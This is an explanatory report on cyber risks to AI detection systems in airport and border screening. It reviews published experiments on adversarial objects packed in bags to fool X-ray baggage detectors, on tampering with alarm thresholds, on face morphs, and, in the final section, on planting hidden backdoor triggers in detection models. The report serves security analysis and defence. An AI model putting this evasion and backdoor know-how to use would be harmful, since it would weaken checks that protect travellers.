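# Cyber risks to AI systems used in airport and border security screening

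## How automated screening works at airports and borders

Automated security screening uses machines and software to find weapons, explosives and other prohibited items on people and in their bags, and to confirm that travellers match their documents. At an airport, it separates the public hall from the sterile area, which people may enter only after screening or authorisation. Border authorities run face-matching gates for arriving travellers, and some now also examine scans of checked bags. Cyber risks to these systems include tricks that make unaltered software give wrong answers, unauthorised changes to the software or its data, and attacks that stop the equipment from working.

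In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers and bags before flights, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) controls entry to the country. *TSA Modernization* (Sununu, 2026), testimony to Congress on behalf of the large US airlines, reports that TSA screened more than 906 million passengers, 480 million checked bags and 2.1 billion carry-on bags in 2025. That is about 5.8 million carry-on bags a day, too many to open, so the software's output largely determines which bags and people get a closer look.

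### From the document check to the aircraft

A passenger at a US checkpoint starts at a Credential Authentication Technology (CAT) unit. In *Role of Technology in Aviation Security*, Gould and Wilson (2023) explained to Congress on TSA's behalf that the unit scans the security features of a passport or driving licence and displays the document for an officer to compare with the passenger's face. It also queries Secure Flight, TSA's prescreening system, which returns one of three statuses: standard, PreCheck (lighter screening for vetted travellers) or selectee (closer screening). A newer version, CAT-2, adds a camera and automatically compares the passenger's face with the document photo.

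The passenger's status matters as much as the document because it determines which machines screen them next. PreCheck passengers mostly walk through a metal detector, while standard passengers enter a body scanner, which images a person to find objects under clothing. The table covers both the traveller and the bag to the end of the journey.

| Stage | What the machine measures | What its software decides | Who acts on the result |
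|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Document features; on CAT-2 also a live face | Whether the document looks genuine, whether the face matches | Officer at the podium, or an automatic gate |
| Carry-on X-ray or CT | X-rays that pass through the bag | Whether and where the scan resembles a threat | Screener at a display, then an officer who searches the bag |
| Metal detector | Disturbance of a magnetic field | Whether the signal exceeds a set level | Officer at the lane |
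| Body scanner | Millimetre waves that reflect from the body | Whether and where an object lies under clothing | Officer, with a pat-down |
| Trace detector | Chemical residue on a swab | Whether the residue matches an explosive | Officer settling an alarm |
| Checked-bag CT | X-rays from many angles | Whether the bag may hold explosives | Conveyor for a cleared bag, screener for an alarm |
| Border face gate | A live face | Whether it matches a photograph on file | The gate, or a border officer if there is no match |

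Software controls much of what these machines do, and TSA can replace it without buying new hardware. According to Gould and Wilson, in June 2023 the agency finished installing a new body scanner algorithm meant to raise detection and halve the need for pat-downs. Software also controls how bags move. *Transportation Screening Equipment (TSE) Cybersecurity Briefing* (Colón, 2023), a talk by a TSA specialist, describes automated lanes where the conveyor pushes a bag that has set off an alarm into a separate area. If the software wrongly clears a bag, the conveyor carries it on to its owner.

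### How an X-ray image forms

An X-ray scanner sends a beam of known intensity I0 into a bag and measures the intensity I that comes out on the other side. For a single uniform material the two obey the attenuation law

I = I0·exp(−μx)

where x is the thickness of the material and μ its attenuation coefficient, a number that depends on density, on chemical composition and on the energy of the X-rays. If μx equals 1, about 37% of the beam gets through. If it equals 2, about 14% does.

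When objects in a bag overlap in the X-ray beam, their exponents add: I = I0·exp(−(μ1x1 + μ2x2 + …)). Each pixel of a flat image records only that sum, so two centimetres of a material with μ = 0.5 per centimetre and half a centimetre of a material with μ = 2 per centimetre give the same grey value. Overlap also reduces contrast. An object with μx = 0.2 alone in the beam lowers the transmitted intensity from 100% to 82%, which is easy to see. The same object in line with clutter that already blocks 95% of the beam lowers it from 5% to 4.1%, a change that noise can hide.

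Most security scanners measure at two X-ray energies to recover some of the lost information. Taking logarithms turns the attenuation law into ln(I0/I) = μx, and dividing the result at one energy by the result at the other cancels the thickness x. The ratio depends only on the material, and the scanner uses a look-up table to convert it into a colour. When items overlap, the ratio describes the mixture, so the colour on the screen may not match any item in the bag. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025) lists clutter and overlap among the main obstacles to automation, along with weak texture, low resolution from fast scanning, and differences between scanner models.

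Computed tomography (CT) addresses the overlap problem by taking X-ray measurements from many angles. For each ray, the sum of μ along its path equals ln(I0/I). With enough rays, a computer can solve these equations for μ in each small cube of the bag and separate objects that overlap in a flat image. A screener can rotate the resulting volume, view it in slices and digitally remove a laptop to see what lies around it. However, metal distorts the reconstruction, and CT machines cost more and work more slowly than those that produce flat images. CT also requires more computation to produce an image, and a fault in the reconstruction step would affect both the detection software and what the screener sees.

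Cani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the vast majority of X-ray screening equipment in use produced flat images. TSA had 781 checkpoint CT machines in October 2023 and needed 2,263. Gould and Wilson expected the CT rollout to finish around 2042 and the CAT rollout around 2049. Sununu reverses those two dates and adds that both rollouts could be complete by 2029 with enough money. Checkpoints will therefore use both flat X-ray and CT machines for years, and evidence about each type will apply to the lanes that use it.

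### From an image to an alarm

Automated threat detection software marks suspected weapons, explosives or other prohibited items in a scan. Researchers mostly treat this as object detection, in which a neural network takes in the image and returns a list of rectangles, each with a class (such as "knife") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The scores rank the detections, but a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a knife only if the developers have calibrated the scores as probabilities. The machine raises an alarm if any score exceeds a threshold.

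Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another. The miss rate is the share of real threats that a system fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items or people that it does flag. Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 bags through a detector, and 100 of them contain a threat. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Threshold | Threats missed, of 100 | Miss rate | False alarms, of 9,900 | False alarm rate |
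|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 4% | 2,475 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10% | 990 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 25 | 25% | 198 | 2% |

The same network produces all three rows. Anyone able to edit one setting could move the machine from the top row to the bottom one, and at the checkpoint the change would look like an improvement because the queue would speed up. There is real pressure to move in that direction, because at 5.8 million carry-on bags a day, every percentage point of false alarms means about 58,000 more bags to examine. Official standards therefore limit both missed detections and false alarms. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), an audit by the investigative arm of the US Congress, explains that TSA's detection standards set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false alarm rate for each technology.

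Threats are far rarer in real traffic than in laboratory tests. If one bag in 100,000 holds a threat, the detector in the middle row has a 90% chance of catching it and will raise about 10,000 false alarms on the other bags. Nearly every alarm screeners handle is therefore false, which affects how they come to treat alarms.

Academic papers usually report mean average precision (mAP), a summary score for object detectors, and seldom report miss rates. To compute it for one class, researchers sort the network's rectangles by confidence score and work down the list, recording precision (the share of rectangles so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real items found so far) at each step. The area under the resulting curve is the average precision, and the mean over all classes is mAP. A rectangle counts as correct only if it overlaps the true one closely enough. Overlap is the area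 the two rectangles share divided by the total area they cover together. mAP50 requires an overlap of at least 50%, while mAP50:95 averages the score over a series of cut-offs from 50% to 95%.

mAP combines a detector's performance at every threshold, whereas an airport machine runs at one, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that the detector misses 10% of threats. A badly placed rectangle lowers the score even if the right bag would still have been searched, and a good average can hide poor performance on one class of object. The score also depends on the test images. Cani and colleagues compared ten detectors on six public datasets, one of which, HiXray, has 45,364 images of everyday objects and none of firearms or knives. They also warn that researchers compute mAP in more than one way, so two papers' figures may not be comparable even on the same images.

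### Matching faces

Face-matching software converts a photograph into a template, a list of numbers designed to be similar for two pictures of the same person. It scores the similarity of two templates and accepts them as a match if the score passes a threshold. The dangerous error at a face gate is a false positive, in which the software accepts a wrong match, whereas in bag screening it is a false negative, in which the detector misses a threat.

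CAT-2 performs one-to-one matching, comparing the live face with the photograph on the passenger's document or with one sent from the passenger's phone. One-to-many matching does not use the document. In the Touchless ID programme, as TSA describes it, CBP's Traveler Verification Service makes a template of the live face and searches a gallery of templates made from photographs that passengers had already given the government, for example for a passport or visa. The gallery covers that day's travellers who have opted in.

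Searching a gallery is more likely to produce a false match than comparing a face with a single template. If one comparison wrongly accepts a stranger with probability f, and the comparisons are independent, a search through N templates wrongly accepts the stranger with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N. With f at one in 100,000 and 5,000 people in the gallery, this probability is almost 5%. Operators can reduce it by keeping galleries small or requiring a higher match score, but a higher score turns away more genuine passengers. Single comparisons and gallery searches both also depend on the reference picture. An attacker can exploit this without touching the software by using a face morph, a photograph blended from two people so that both may match it.

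These systems have spread fast, and more of them now operate without an officer at the front. Biometric Update counted CAT-2 units at nearly 250 airports in August 2025 and described border gates where CBP compares arriving travellers with photographs from passports, visas or earlier entries. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in January that Touchless ID would expand to 65 airports that spring. At Houston's two airports, gates run by the identity company CLEAR verify members in under five seconds and let them bypass the TSA podium, according to Houston Airports' *New eGate technology speeds screening for travelers at IAH and HOU* (2025). TSA's own self-service gates were working at three major airports by June 2026, according to ABC News' *New self-service TSA ID checks at some airports could help save time* (2026). *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel*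 (Liang, 2026) described further gates in September as part of a broad move to digital identity. If a gate wrongly accepts a traveller, that person goes on to physical screening under someone else's name, and possibly with someone else's screening status.

### What the screener sees

Screeners look at images that software has already processed and sometimes deliberately altered. Threat image projection inserts artificial threats into X-ray images to train and test screeners. The screener sees what looks like a real bag with a weapon in it and responds. The machine then reveals that the weapon was artificial and records a hit or a miss. This keeps screeners alert to objects they may never see on an ordinary shift and gives managers a measure of the screeners' performance, though not of the detection software's. GAO's audit mentions X-ray units with this feature as older equipment that TSA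 was phasing out in 2018. The feature matters for security because it is designed to change the image before the screener sees it.

Under alarm-only viewing, a screener sees only the images the software flags. US airports screen checked bags this way. According to TSA's account of the system at Long Beach Airport in California, an officer reviews the image of a bag that has set off an alarm and either clears the bag or sends it for a physical search. The vast majority of bags set off no alarm and travel along the conveyor and onto the aircraft without any contact with TSA staff.

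Suppose the software misses 10% of threats, and screeners who view unflagged images overlook 30% of the threats in them. If these mistakes are independent and every alarm leads to a proper search, a checkpoint lets through 3% of threats when screeners view every image and 10% when they view only images that trigger an alarm. With alarm-only viewing, any attack that raises the software's miss rate raises the checkpoint's miss rate by the same amount, because no one checks the images the software clears.

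The person who reviews the scan images can work in a different building. According to the supplier's account, published by HSToday, the US Department of Homeland Security demonstrated in June 2022 that CT images of carry-on and checked bags could be sent to remote reviewers in near real time. TSA's roadmap for checked baggage describes future regional centres that would resolve alarms for several airports.

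### Scans that cross borders, and models that read them

Since 2025, some foreign airports have also sent bag images to the United States. Under International Remote Baggage Screening, the airport scans a checked bag before departure and CBP officers examine the image during the flight. Passenger Terminal Today reported a trial with American Airlines from Sydney to Los Angeles in April 2025. Regular service began at Incheon, near Seoul, in August 2025, and CT volumes are sent to US authorities in DICOS, a standard file format for security images, according to AviationPros' *Incheon Launches First Cross-Border Remote Baggage Screening System with U.S. Customs* (2026). *International Remote Baggage Screening*, by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which helped to build the system, describes the links between airlines, customs agencies and TSA as cloud-based. By August 2026, PNNL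 (2026) listed routes from London and Seoul to Atlanta, and from Seoul to Minneapolis and Detroit. Bags on these routes go directly to the connecting flight unless CBP asks to inspect them.

CBP's review did not at first replace any TSA screening, but a companion programme, One Stop Security, lets passengers and bags skip TSA rescreening in the United States if the departure airport has screened them to a comparable standard. Newsroom America reported that United Airlines brought the programme to its Sydney–San Francisco route in December 2026. A domestic US flight can now carry a bag whose only security scan took place on another continent, so that flight's safety depends on the foreign machine and its operator. Officers who judge the bag from a transmitted image also depend on the file being complete, unaltered and matched to the right bag.

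The equipment at each end is built on ordinary computers. Colón's briefing names versions of Linux and Windows that meet TSA's requirements for screening machines, and notes that each machine also comes with network devices and with small controllers running firmware that technicians easily overlook when they secure the system. One problem it lists is the habit of treating screening technology as exempt from cybersecurity because it does an operational job. TSA wants what it calls open architecture, in which any vendor could supply a detection algorithm for another vendor's scanner. Gould and Wilson argue plausibly that this would allow a faster response to new threats, but it would also increase the number of companies whose code and update channels TSA has to trust.

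Research on detection software has moved towards vision-language models, which take in an image and a written question and answer in words. Velayudhan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *STING-BEE*, built one for baggage because conventional detectors recognise only the categories they have learned and lose accuracy on scanners from other makers. They packed and scanned bags to create a dataset of 46,642 X-ray images covering 21 categories, wrote a caption for each image, and trained a model that can describe a scan, point to an item and answer questions about it. Only 949 of the images contain no threat, so the dataset is of little use for estimating false alarms in real traffic. *OneFocus* (2026) proposes a single vision-language model for X-ray screening, and *CRaFT-XDet* (2026) proposes a new detector for dual-energy scans. All three are research systems. If airports adopt vision-language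 models, the typed question will be another input that needs protection.

### The ways to attack the chain

Six types of attack cover most of what could go wrong on purpose.

- An evasion attack changes what is in front of the scanner or camera so that an intact model gives a wrong answer.
- Poisoning corrupts the data from which a model learns, usually long before the machine reaches an airport.
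- A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.
- Tampering is an unauthorised change to a deployed model, its software, its settings (the alarm threshold, for example) or its output.
- Database manipulation alters the records on which a sound machine relies, such as a passenger's screening status or reference photograph.
- Denial of service stops a machine, a network or a database from working, so that nobody gets an answer at all.

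These attacks require very different levels of access. Evasion requires only the chance to present a bag or a face, which any passenger has. Poisoning and backdoors require some control over the training data or a supplier, and tampering requires a way into the deployed equipment or its updates.

A denial-of service attack causes a visible outage. Screens go dark, queues grow, and within minutes staff know they must close the lane or check documents by eye and search by hand. The harm is delay and cost, at least at first. According to Sununu, lines at some US airports exceeded three and four hours during the 2026 funding shutdown because of a staff shortage, even though the machines were still running. An outage becomes a security problem when the fallback is weaker than the machine it replaces, or when supervisors hurry people through because the hall is crowded.

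The other five can produce a silent failure, in which the machine keeps running but wrongly returns "clear" or "match". Nothing at the lane reveals the error, and the alarm statistics may not either. In the example of one threat per 100,000 bags, a detector that lost all ability to recognise real threats but kept its usual false alarms would go from about 10,001 alarms to 10,000. Routine checks also offer little protection, since GAO found that the regular calibration of deployed machines showed only that they were minimally operational. To discover the loss, someone has to send a realistic test item through the machine or use another method to inspect a bag that the machine has already cleared.

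## Experiments that fool X-ray baggage detectors

Most research on evasion attacks, which fool a detector without altering its software, uses ordinary photographs. In *X-Adv*, the founding experiment on baggage, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) made physical objects and packed them beside knives and scissors, and the detectors' scores fell sharply. Much of the later discussion of attacks on baggage screening rests on that one study.

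### What counts as evasion

Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, give the usual definition for pictures. Let x be an image, y the correct answer, and θ the numbers that a network has learned. A loss function L(x, θ, y) measures how wrong the network's answer is. Training searches for the θ that makes the loss small. The attacker takes θ as fixed and searches for a change δ to the image that makes the loss large:

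max L(x + δ, θ, y), over all δ in Δ

Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. In most digital experiments, it contains every change that alters no pixel by more than a small amount ε. For example, if ε is 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, no pixel changes by more than about 3% of the scale, and a person would struggle to see any difference.

A passenger cannot edit pixels, so baggage needs a different version. In slightly simplified notation, Liu and colleagues write the scan as R(x1, …, xm), where x1 to xm are the items in the bag and R is the imaging process. The attacker packs one more thing, a, from the set A of objects that someone could really make and carry:

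min M[f(R(x1, …, xm, a)), y], over all a in A

Here f is the detector and M is a score for its performance. The attacker chooses a but cannot control R or f, and only partly controls where items lie when the bag reaches the machine.

In an evasion attack, the software misses a weapon that is still visible in the image. Simple concealment does not count, because if someone covers a weapon so thoroughly that nobody could recognise it, the software has made no mistake in missing it.

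A detector can fail in several ways, with very different consequences at a checkpoint. It may miss an item. It may give an item the wrong label, but a folding knife labelled as a utility knife still sets off an alarm. It may also report items that do not exist, which sends harmless bags to be searched and slows the lane. Research papers often count all of these as successful attacks.

### Why patterns that fool cameras fail under X-rays

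The best-known physical attacks on cameras use printed patterns on road signs, stickers or clothing. They work because a camera records light reflected from a surface, and a thin layer of ink can change the colour of that light.

An X-ray scanner records the X-rays that pass through an object, and ink blocks almost none of them. For a layer of ink a hundredth of a millimetre thick, with an attenuation coefficient μ of 0.2 per centimetre, the exponent μx in the attenuation law is 0.0002, so the ink removes 0.02% of the beam. That is about a twentieth of one level on a scale of 256 grey levels, so a printed pattern does not show up in the image.

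The same law prevents a passenger from making many of the changes a digital attacker can make. Everything in the beam adds a positive term to the exponent, so an extra object can darken a pixel but never brighten it. The scanner also assigns colours by material, so most combinations of colour and brightness cannot occur. Finally, a bag can reach the scanner at any angle with its contents shifted, and an object's outline changes as it turns. Experiments that edit X-ray images pixel by pixel, with none of these limits, are weak evidence of what a passenger could achieve.

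### Attacking a model that the attacker has never seen

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its learned numbers, and can calculate which changes will reduce its performance most. A black-box attacker has no such access, and often builds the attack on a surrogate, a substitute model trained for the same task, in the hope that the attack will also work on the real target. Researchers call this transfer. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial access, and might know the network's design but not its learned numbers, or might see its scores for test images.

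An airport machine is close to a black box. Vendors keep their detection models secret, and a passenger could test an object only by sending it through a checkpoint, where a failed attempt would probably lead to a bag search. An insider, or someone who had obtained a machine, would be in a much better position.

Attacks can fail to transfer even when the differences are small. Winter and colleagues tested an older white-box attack on YOLOv3, a widely used photograph detector. The attack reduced mAP from 78.72 to 1.88 (on a scale of 0 to 100, which this section uses throughout) on the implementation it was built for, but only from 75.84 to 59.47 on another implementation of the same design. A recent attack on another detector reduced mAP to 13.23, but mAP was 66.56 when the researchers resized the attacked pictures to their original dimensions. They also found that modern attacks transferred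 poorly to detectors built on transformers, a type of network that relates every part of an image to every other part.

These results come from faint digital changes to photographs. Winter and colleagues left out physical attacks because lighting, printing and camera angle are too hard to standardise. A solid object in a bag changes the image much more than faint noise does, and the change may survive resizing better. The results are still a good reason not to assume that an attack on a laboratory model will work on a vendor's model.

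### What X-Adv found on existing images

Liu and colleagues first ran digital simulations on two public datasets. OPIXray has 7,109 training images and 1,776 test images covering five kinds of knives and scissors. HiXray has 36,295 training images and 9,069 test images covering eight categories, including batteries, liquids and laptops. The team attacked four detectors: SSD, which finds objects in a single pass; Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them; and DOAM and LIM, two methods designed for X-ray images.

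The table gives mAP on OPIXray. The "plain objects" column is a control: the researchers inserted similar objects without optimising them to fool a detector. The last column gives the range of results for attacks the researchers built on each of the other three detectors.

| Detector under attack | Clean images | Plain objects | Attack built on this detector | Attack built on another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
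| SSD | 72.23 | 61.46 | 19.20 | 26.90–45.60 |
| Faster R-CNN | 64.92 | 53.05 | 23.33 | 28.37–30.01 |
| DOAM | 74.02 | 67.79 | 23.05 | 38.59–55.12 |
| LIM | 73.07 | 66.44 | 22.46 | 39.31–53.67 |

DOAM lost 51 points in the white-box test. The plain objects lowered its score by only 6, so clutter alone does not explain the drop. For Faster R-CNN, though, clutter accounts for 12 of the 42 points it lost.

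Attacks transferred from one detector to another were weaker but still worked. DOAM's score fell by 19 to 35 points under attacks built on other detectors. The effect was smaller on HiXray, where DOAM's score fell from 63.43 to 38.96 in the white-box test and to between 44.99 and 48.18 when the attack was built on another model. Plain objects alone lowered the score to 54.23, so ordinary clutter could explain half or more of the loss from transferred attacks. Large items such as laptops were barely affected.

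These figures may not apply to modern equipment, for two reasons. All four detectors used the same backbone, the part of a network that extracts features from an image, and the same training images, which makes it easier for attacks to transfer between them. They were also fairly weak by later standards. In *Seeing Through the Data* (2023), Isaac-Medina, Yucer and colleagues tested six newer designs on clean OPIXray images and obtained mAP between 85.1 and 91.5, against 65 to 74 for the four that Liu and colleagues attacked. The best of the six on OPIXray had a transformer backbone, and photograph attacks transferred badly to transformers. Neither study tested whether such a detector also resists attacks that use physical objects in bags.

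### What the drops mean for missed weapons

The fall in mAP from 74 to 23 does not show how many more weapons DOAM missed, because mAP also falls when a detector finds a weapon but mislabels it. If an attack made a detector swap the labels for folding knives and utility knives, average precision for both classes would fall to zero or close to it, but every one of those bags would still set off an alarm.

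A comparison in X-Adv shows how misleading mAP can be here. The main attack was designed to cause any kind of error, while a second version was designed to make DOAM treat prohibited items as background, which is what a smuggler would want. Counting only detections with a confidence of at least 0.8, Liu and colleagues recorded more missed items for the background version (1,632) than for the main attack (1,274). But the main attack reduced mAP further, to 23.05 rather than 38.82, partly because it produced many confident false detections, each of which would cause an alarm at a real lane.

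*Seeing Through the Data* counts 1,781 prohibited items in the OPIXray test set. If the miss counts cover the whole set, the miss rates were about 92% and 72%. These are the most worrying numbers in the study, but the detector used a strict threshold of 0.8, so it would have missed some of the items on clean images too. A machine with a lower threshold would miss fewer of them under attack. The attacker also had full access to the model. Finally, the study counted missed items, whereas an airport needs to know how many bags containing such items would get through. If the detector misses a knife but wrongly marks something beside it, an officer may open the bag and find the knife anyway.

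A buyer would need to know what share of threat bags raise no alarm at the machine's actual threshold, with and without the attack. X-Adv reports its physical results as mean average precision (mAP), which does not provide this figure.

### The physical test

For the physical test, Liu and colleagues made 16 objects from an attack computed on a DOAM model. They packed the objects in boxes and bags with belongings lent by staff and students, then took 80 test images on a commercial scanner of a type common in stations and airports. They ran three detectors on these images, having trained the detectors on their own scans from the same machine.

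| Detector | Clean | Best placement | After small shifts | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOAM | 91.35 | 33.16 | 50.97 | 76.17 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.35 | 24.67 | 57.38 | 75.57 |
| LIM | 96.20 | 29.46 | 51.38 | 77.26 |

The attack clearly still worked when moved from simulation to a real scanner, and it was about as effective against Faster R-CNN and LIM as against DOAM. Placement made a large difference. DOAM lost 58 points when the researchers chose the best position, 40 after small shifts and rotations, and 15 when they placed the objects at random. Objects shift as bags are carried, stacked and tipped onto conveyors, so the best-placement results are closer to an upper limit than to what a traveller could expect. The physical test included no plain objects for comparison, so some of the 15-point loss under random placement may come from having any extra object in the bag.

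Eighty images is a small sample. If a detector missed half of 80 independent items, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would run from about 39% to 61%. With four classes of item, there are about 20 images per class, and the interval for each class widens to roughly 28% to 72%. The images were also not fully independent, because they reused the same 16 objects.

The researchers also released XAD, a larger set of physical scans. Its test portion contains 210 clean images and four attacked versions of each, in increasing order of severity. DOAM's mAP fell from 91.74 on the clean images to 27.50 at the highest severity. Researchers can use XAD to test a detector against this attack without making any objects, but it covers only knives and scissors, and the scans come from one model of scanner.

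Objects optimised against one category of item still worked fairly well beside another. In simulation, objects developed on HiXray reduced DOAM's mAP on OPIXray to 29.40, compared with 23.05 for objects developed on OPIXray itself. In the physical test, the score was 45.52, compared with 33.16. A defence based only on the items in its own training set would therefore leave the detector vulnerable to objects developed against other items.

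### Did the attack beat a commercial system?

Liu and colleagues tested their attack on images from a commercial X-ray scanner, but they ran their own models on the images because they could not use the vendor's detection software, which was a trade secret. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than their statement that they "successfully attack a commercial X-ray security inspection system".

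The test therefore shows that the objects keep their effect through the optics and image processing of a real machine, which was uncertain beforehand. The paper gives no evidence on whether the vendor's own detector would have missed the items. A vendor may train on far more images than the few thousand in XAD, combine several models, and set its threshold to favour detection, but its detector may also be no more robust than the laboratory ones.

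The researchers add that an attacker would still find it difficult to get a prohibited item through, because human inspectors also check luggage. They reported their results to two suppliers of inspection equipment and to an airport user, and advised the airport to pay attention to its use of human inspectors. This advice is sound where someone looks at every image, but under alarm-only viewing, a successful attack would keep the image from reaching a screener. X-Adv did not measure how people respond to the attacked images, and separate research covers screeners who work with automated detection.

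### How well the defences worked

The easiest defence in the study to apply was data augmentation. The researchers added simple patches resembling the attack objects to half of the training images and trained the detector again. DOAM's mAP under digital attack rose from 23.05 to 46.69, and its score on clean images hardly changed. In the physical test, mAP under attack rose from 33.16 to 51.16, while the score on clean scans fell by less than one point. That is a good improvement for a small change in training, but the detector still scored about 40 points lower under attack than on clean bags.

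Adversarial training, which generates attacks during training and teaches the network to give the right answer anyway, worked somewhat better. An SSD detector trained against X-Adv attacks scored 53.47 under attack, compared with 19.20 for the undefended SSD, and 73.49 on clean images. The physical version scored 59.15 under attack and 91.12 on clean scans. Training against ordinary pixel noise helped very little.

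So the detector learned to resist the type of attack it was trained on. The test objects were new but made with the same method, and a different method might undo much of the gain. Winter and colleagues found that, for photographs, training on a mix of strong attacks with different aims protected better than training on any single one. Trying this with X-ray images seems reasonable, but it would require a wider range of physically possible attacks than researchers have published so far.

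The remaining defence was a separate classifier meant to recognise attacked images and send them for inspection. Liu and colleagues trained it on attacks from an older method and tested it on X-Adv. On OPIXray it was right only 57% to 63% of the time, and they concluded that it had failed to generalise. However, its area under the ROC curve (AUC) was above 96% in every test. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen attacked image a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so the classifier evidently ranked the images well but its cut-off was in the wrong place. A few examples of the new attack might be enough to correct the cut-off, but a defender would need to have them before the attack.

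None of these defences restored normal performance. A combination might do better, as Liu and colleagues suggest, but they report no test of one.

### Durham University's lookalike firearms

*Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), by Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment at Durham University in the UK. The researchers made harmless objects with the overall shape of a firearm and packed them in bags to see whether detectors would mistake them for weapons. The experiment often appears alongside X-Adv because it also uses the word "adversarial", but it tested for false alarms, not whether a real weapon could get past the software.

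The test set had 200 images of imitations and 200 of real firearms and knives. The abstract gives a false alarm rate "as low as 5%", but the detector with that rate caught only 40.5% of the real threats. The most accurate detector in the experiment caught 81% and raised false alarms on 11.5% of the imitations.

The misses, which occurred with no attacker involved, may be the more important finding. The most accurate detector had caught 99.87% of prohibited items in bags scanned on the machine that supplied its training images. In the new test, it missed 19% of 200 real, undisguised weapons, which were in different bags and scanned on another manufacturer's machine. The experiment does not show how much of the drop came from the scanner and how much from the bags and weapons.

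### Ordinary changes of scanner

A detector learns from images with a particular resolution, viewing angle and colour scheme, and another scanner's images may differ in all three. *Towards Automatic Threat Detection* (2020), a survey of deep learning in X-ray security, describes work by Caldwell and colleagues, who trained detectors with images from various scanners. They found it difficult to transfer detectors between scanners, partly because the scanners' settings were unknown.

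The Durham team's main experiment is evidence to the contrary. Gaus and colleagues trained detectors on bags from one manufacturer's scanner and tested them on bags from another's, then swapped the scanners. Faster R-CNN scored 85 in one direction and 91 in the other, about the same as when training and test images came from one machine. Other designs scored from 76 to 83. Detecting firearms and knives across two reasonably similar scanners may be an easy case.

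Most of the more recent results are worse. The EDS dataset was built to measure this problem. Cani and colleagues describe it as 14,219 images from three machines, which allow six pairings of training and test machine. In *ALDI-ray*, Heidari, Wang and Zuo (2025) report an average mAP of 40.19 over the six pairings for a standard Faster R-CNN. They raised the average to 56.4 by adapting the detector with unlabelled images from the new machine. With a transformer backbone, the adapted detector scored between 61.5 and 79.4, depending on the pairing.

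Those figures need some caution because the scores that Heidari and colleagues list by category average about 50 for the unadapted detector, not 40.19. They also report no score for training and testing on the same machine, so the loss caused by the change of scanner is unknown. Adaptation raised the score by 12 to 16 points, depending on the figures used, which suggests that the mismatch considerably reduced the detector's performance, though some of the gain probably comes from better training in general. Even unlabelled scans from the new machine help, and any airport operator can collect these in large numbers.

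Velayudhan and colleagues set a harder test by training several models on their own baggage dataset and testing how well they identified threats in images from two other datasets. Their own model, STING-BEE, scored highest, with an mAP of 30.1. The models did not have to draw boxes around the threats, so this score is not directly comparable with those above, but it is low for the best model in the test.

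*CRaFT-XDet* claims much better transfer. It reports scores of 88.5 on OPIXray and 81.7 on HiXray for a detector trained on the SIXray dataset and not retrained. The HiXray score is hard to accept. SIXray's labels cover weapons and tools such as guns, knives and wrenches, while HiXray's cover items such as laptops, phones and liquids. A detector cannot identify classes it has never learned, and the paper does not explain how the two sets of labels correspond. It also cites X-Adv as a reason to want more robust detectors but includes no test against adversarial objects.

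If changing the scanner can greatly reduce a detector's accuracy, as these results suggest, then a test on one scanner is weak evidence of how well an attack or defence will work on another. An airport that installs new detection software also needs to measure the software's miss rate on its own scanners before it considers attackers, because otherwise it has no baseline for noticing an attack.

Deliberately hiding items by simple means also lowers detector performance. Isaac-Medina and colleagues tested their six detectors on a dataset that groups purposely hidden items separately. The best detector's mAP was 90.6 on the easy images and 76.5 on the hidden ones, while the weakest fell from 83.5 to 56.6. An attacker who can lower performance this much through ordinary packing may see little reason to build a surrogate model. For security planning, this comparison matters at least as much as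 the white-box results.

### CT, multiple views and the lack of replication

All the attack results above concern flat images. Many scanners take more than one view of a bag. *Towards Automatic Threat Detection* describes an evaluation in which raising an alarm when any view showed a threat worked better than relying on a single view. To evade such a system, an attack would have to succeed in every view. If it succeeded half the time in each of two views, and the results were independent, it would succeed in a quarter of attempts. Real views of the same bag are not independent, so the benefit would be smaller, and X-Adv did not measure it.

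CT makes an attack harder still, at least in principle. Because CT separates overlapping objects, an added object changes the values around a weapon much less than it changes a flat projection. The attacker would also have to mislead a detector that uses the weapon's full three-dimensional shape. But X-Adv worked without hiding the item, by exploiting how a neural network responds to what lies around it, and detectors for CT volumes are also neural networks, so they could have the same weakness. Research such as *Multi-Class 3D Object Detection Within Volumetric 3D Computed Tomography Baggage Security Screening* (2020) deals with finding objects in CT scans of bags that nobody has tampered with. There appears to be no published physical evasion attack on a CT baggage detector, so there is little experimental support for claiming that CT is either immune or vulnerable.

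Flat X-ray experiments have had little replication either. Liu and colleagues published their code and images in 2023, but no independent team appears to have published a repeat of the physical test on a different scanner or on a vendor's own detection software. Part of the reason is that physical experiments take time, equipment and prohibited items. *PADetBench* (2024), a benchmark for physical attacks on object detectors in general, identifies expense and inconsistent evaluation as problems across the field. In baggage screening, secrecy is another reason. A vendor or government laboratory that had repeated X-Adv on a certified machine would have good reasons not to publish the result, so the absence of published successes is only weak evidence that certified machines resist the attack.

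## Experiments that plant hidden triggers in detection models

An attacker who can influence a detector's training can choose a signal in advance and train the network to respond to it, rather than search for an object that happens to fool it. Researchers have done this many times with detectors for photographs, video and thermal images, but none appears to have published an experiment on a baggage X-ray or CT detector. The evidence for this risk at airports is therefore weaker than the evidence for evasion, where X-Adv at least used a real scanner.

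### How a detector learns a hidden rule

If an attacker controls some of the training images or their labels, training looks for the θ that minimises the total loss

Σ L(x, θ, y) over the clean images + Σ L(x′, θ, y′) over the poisoned images

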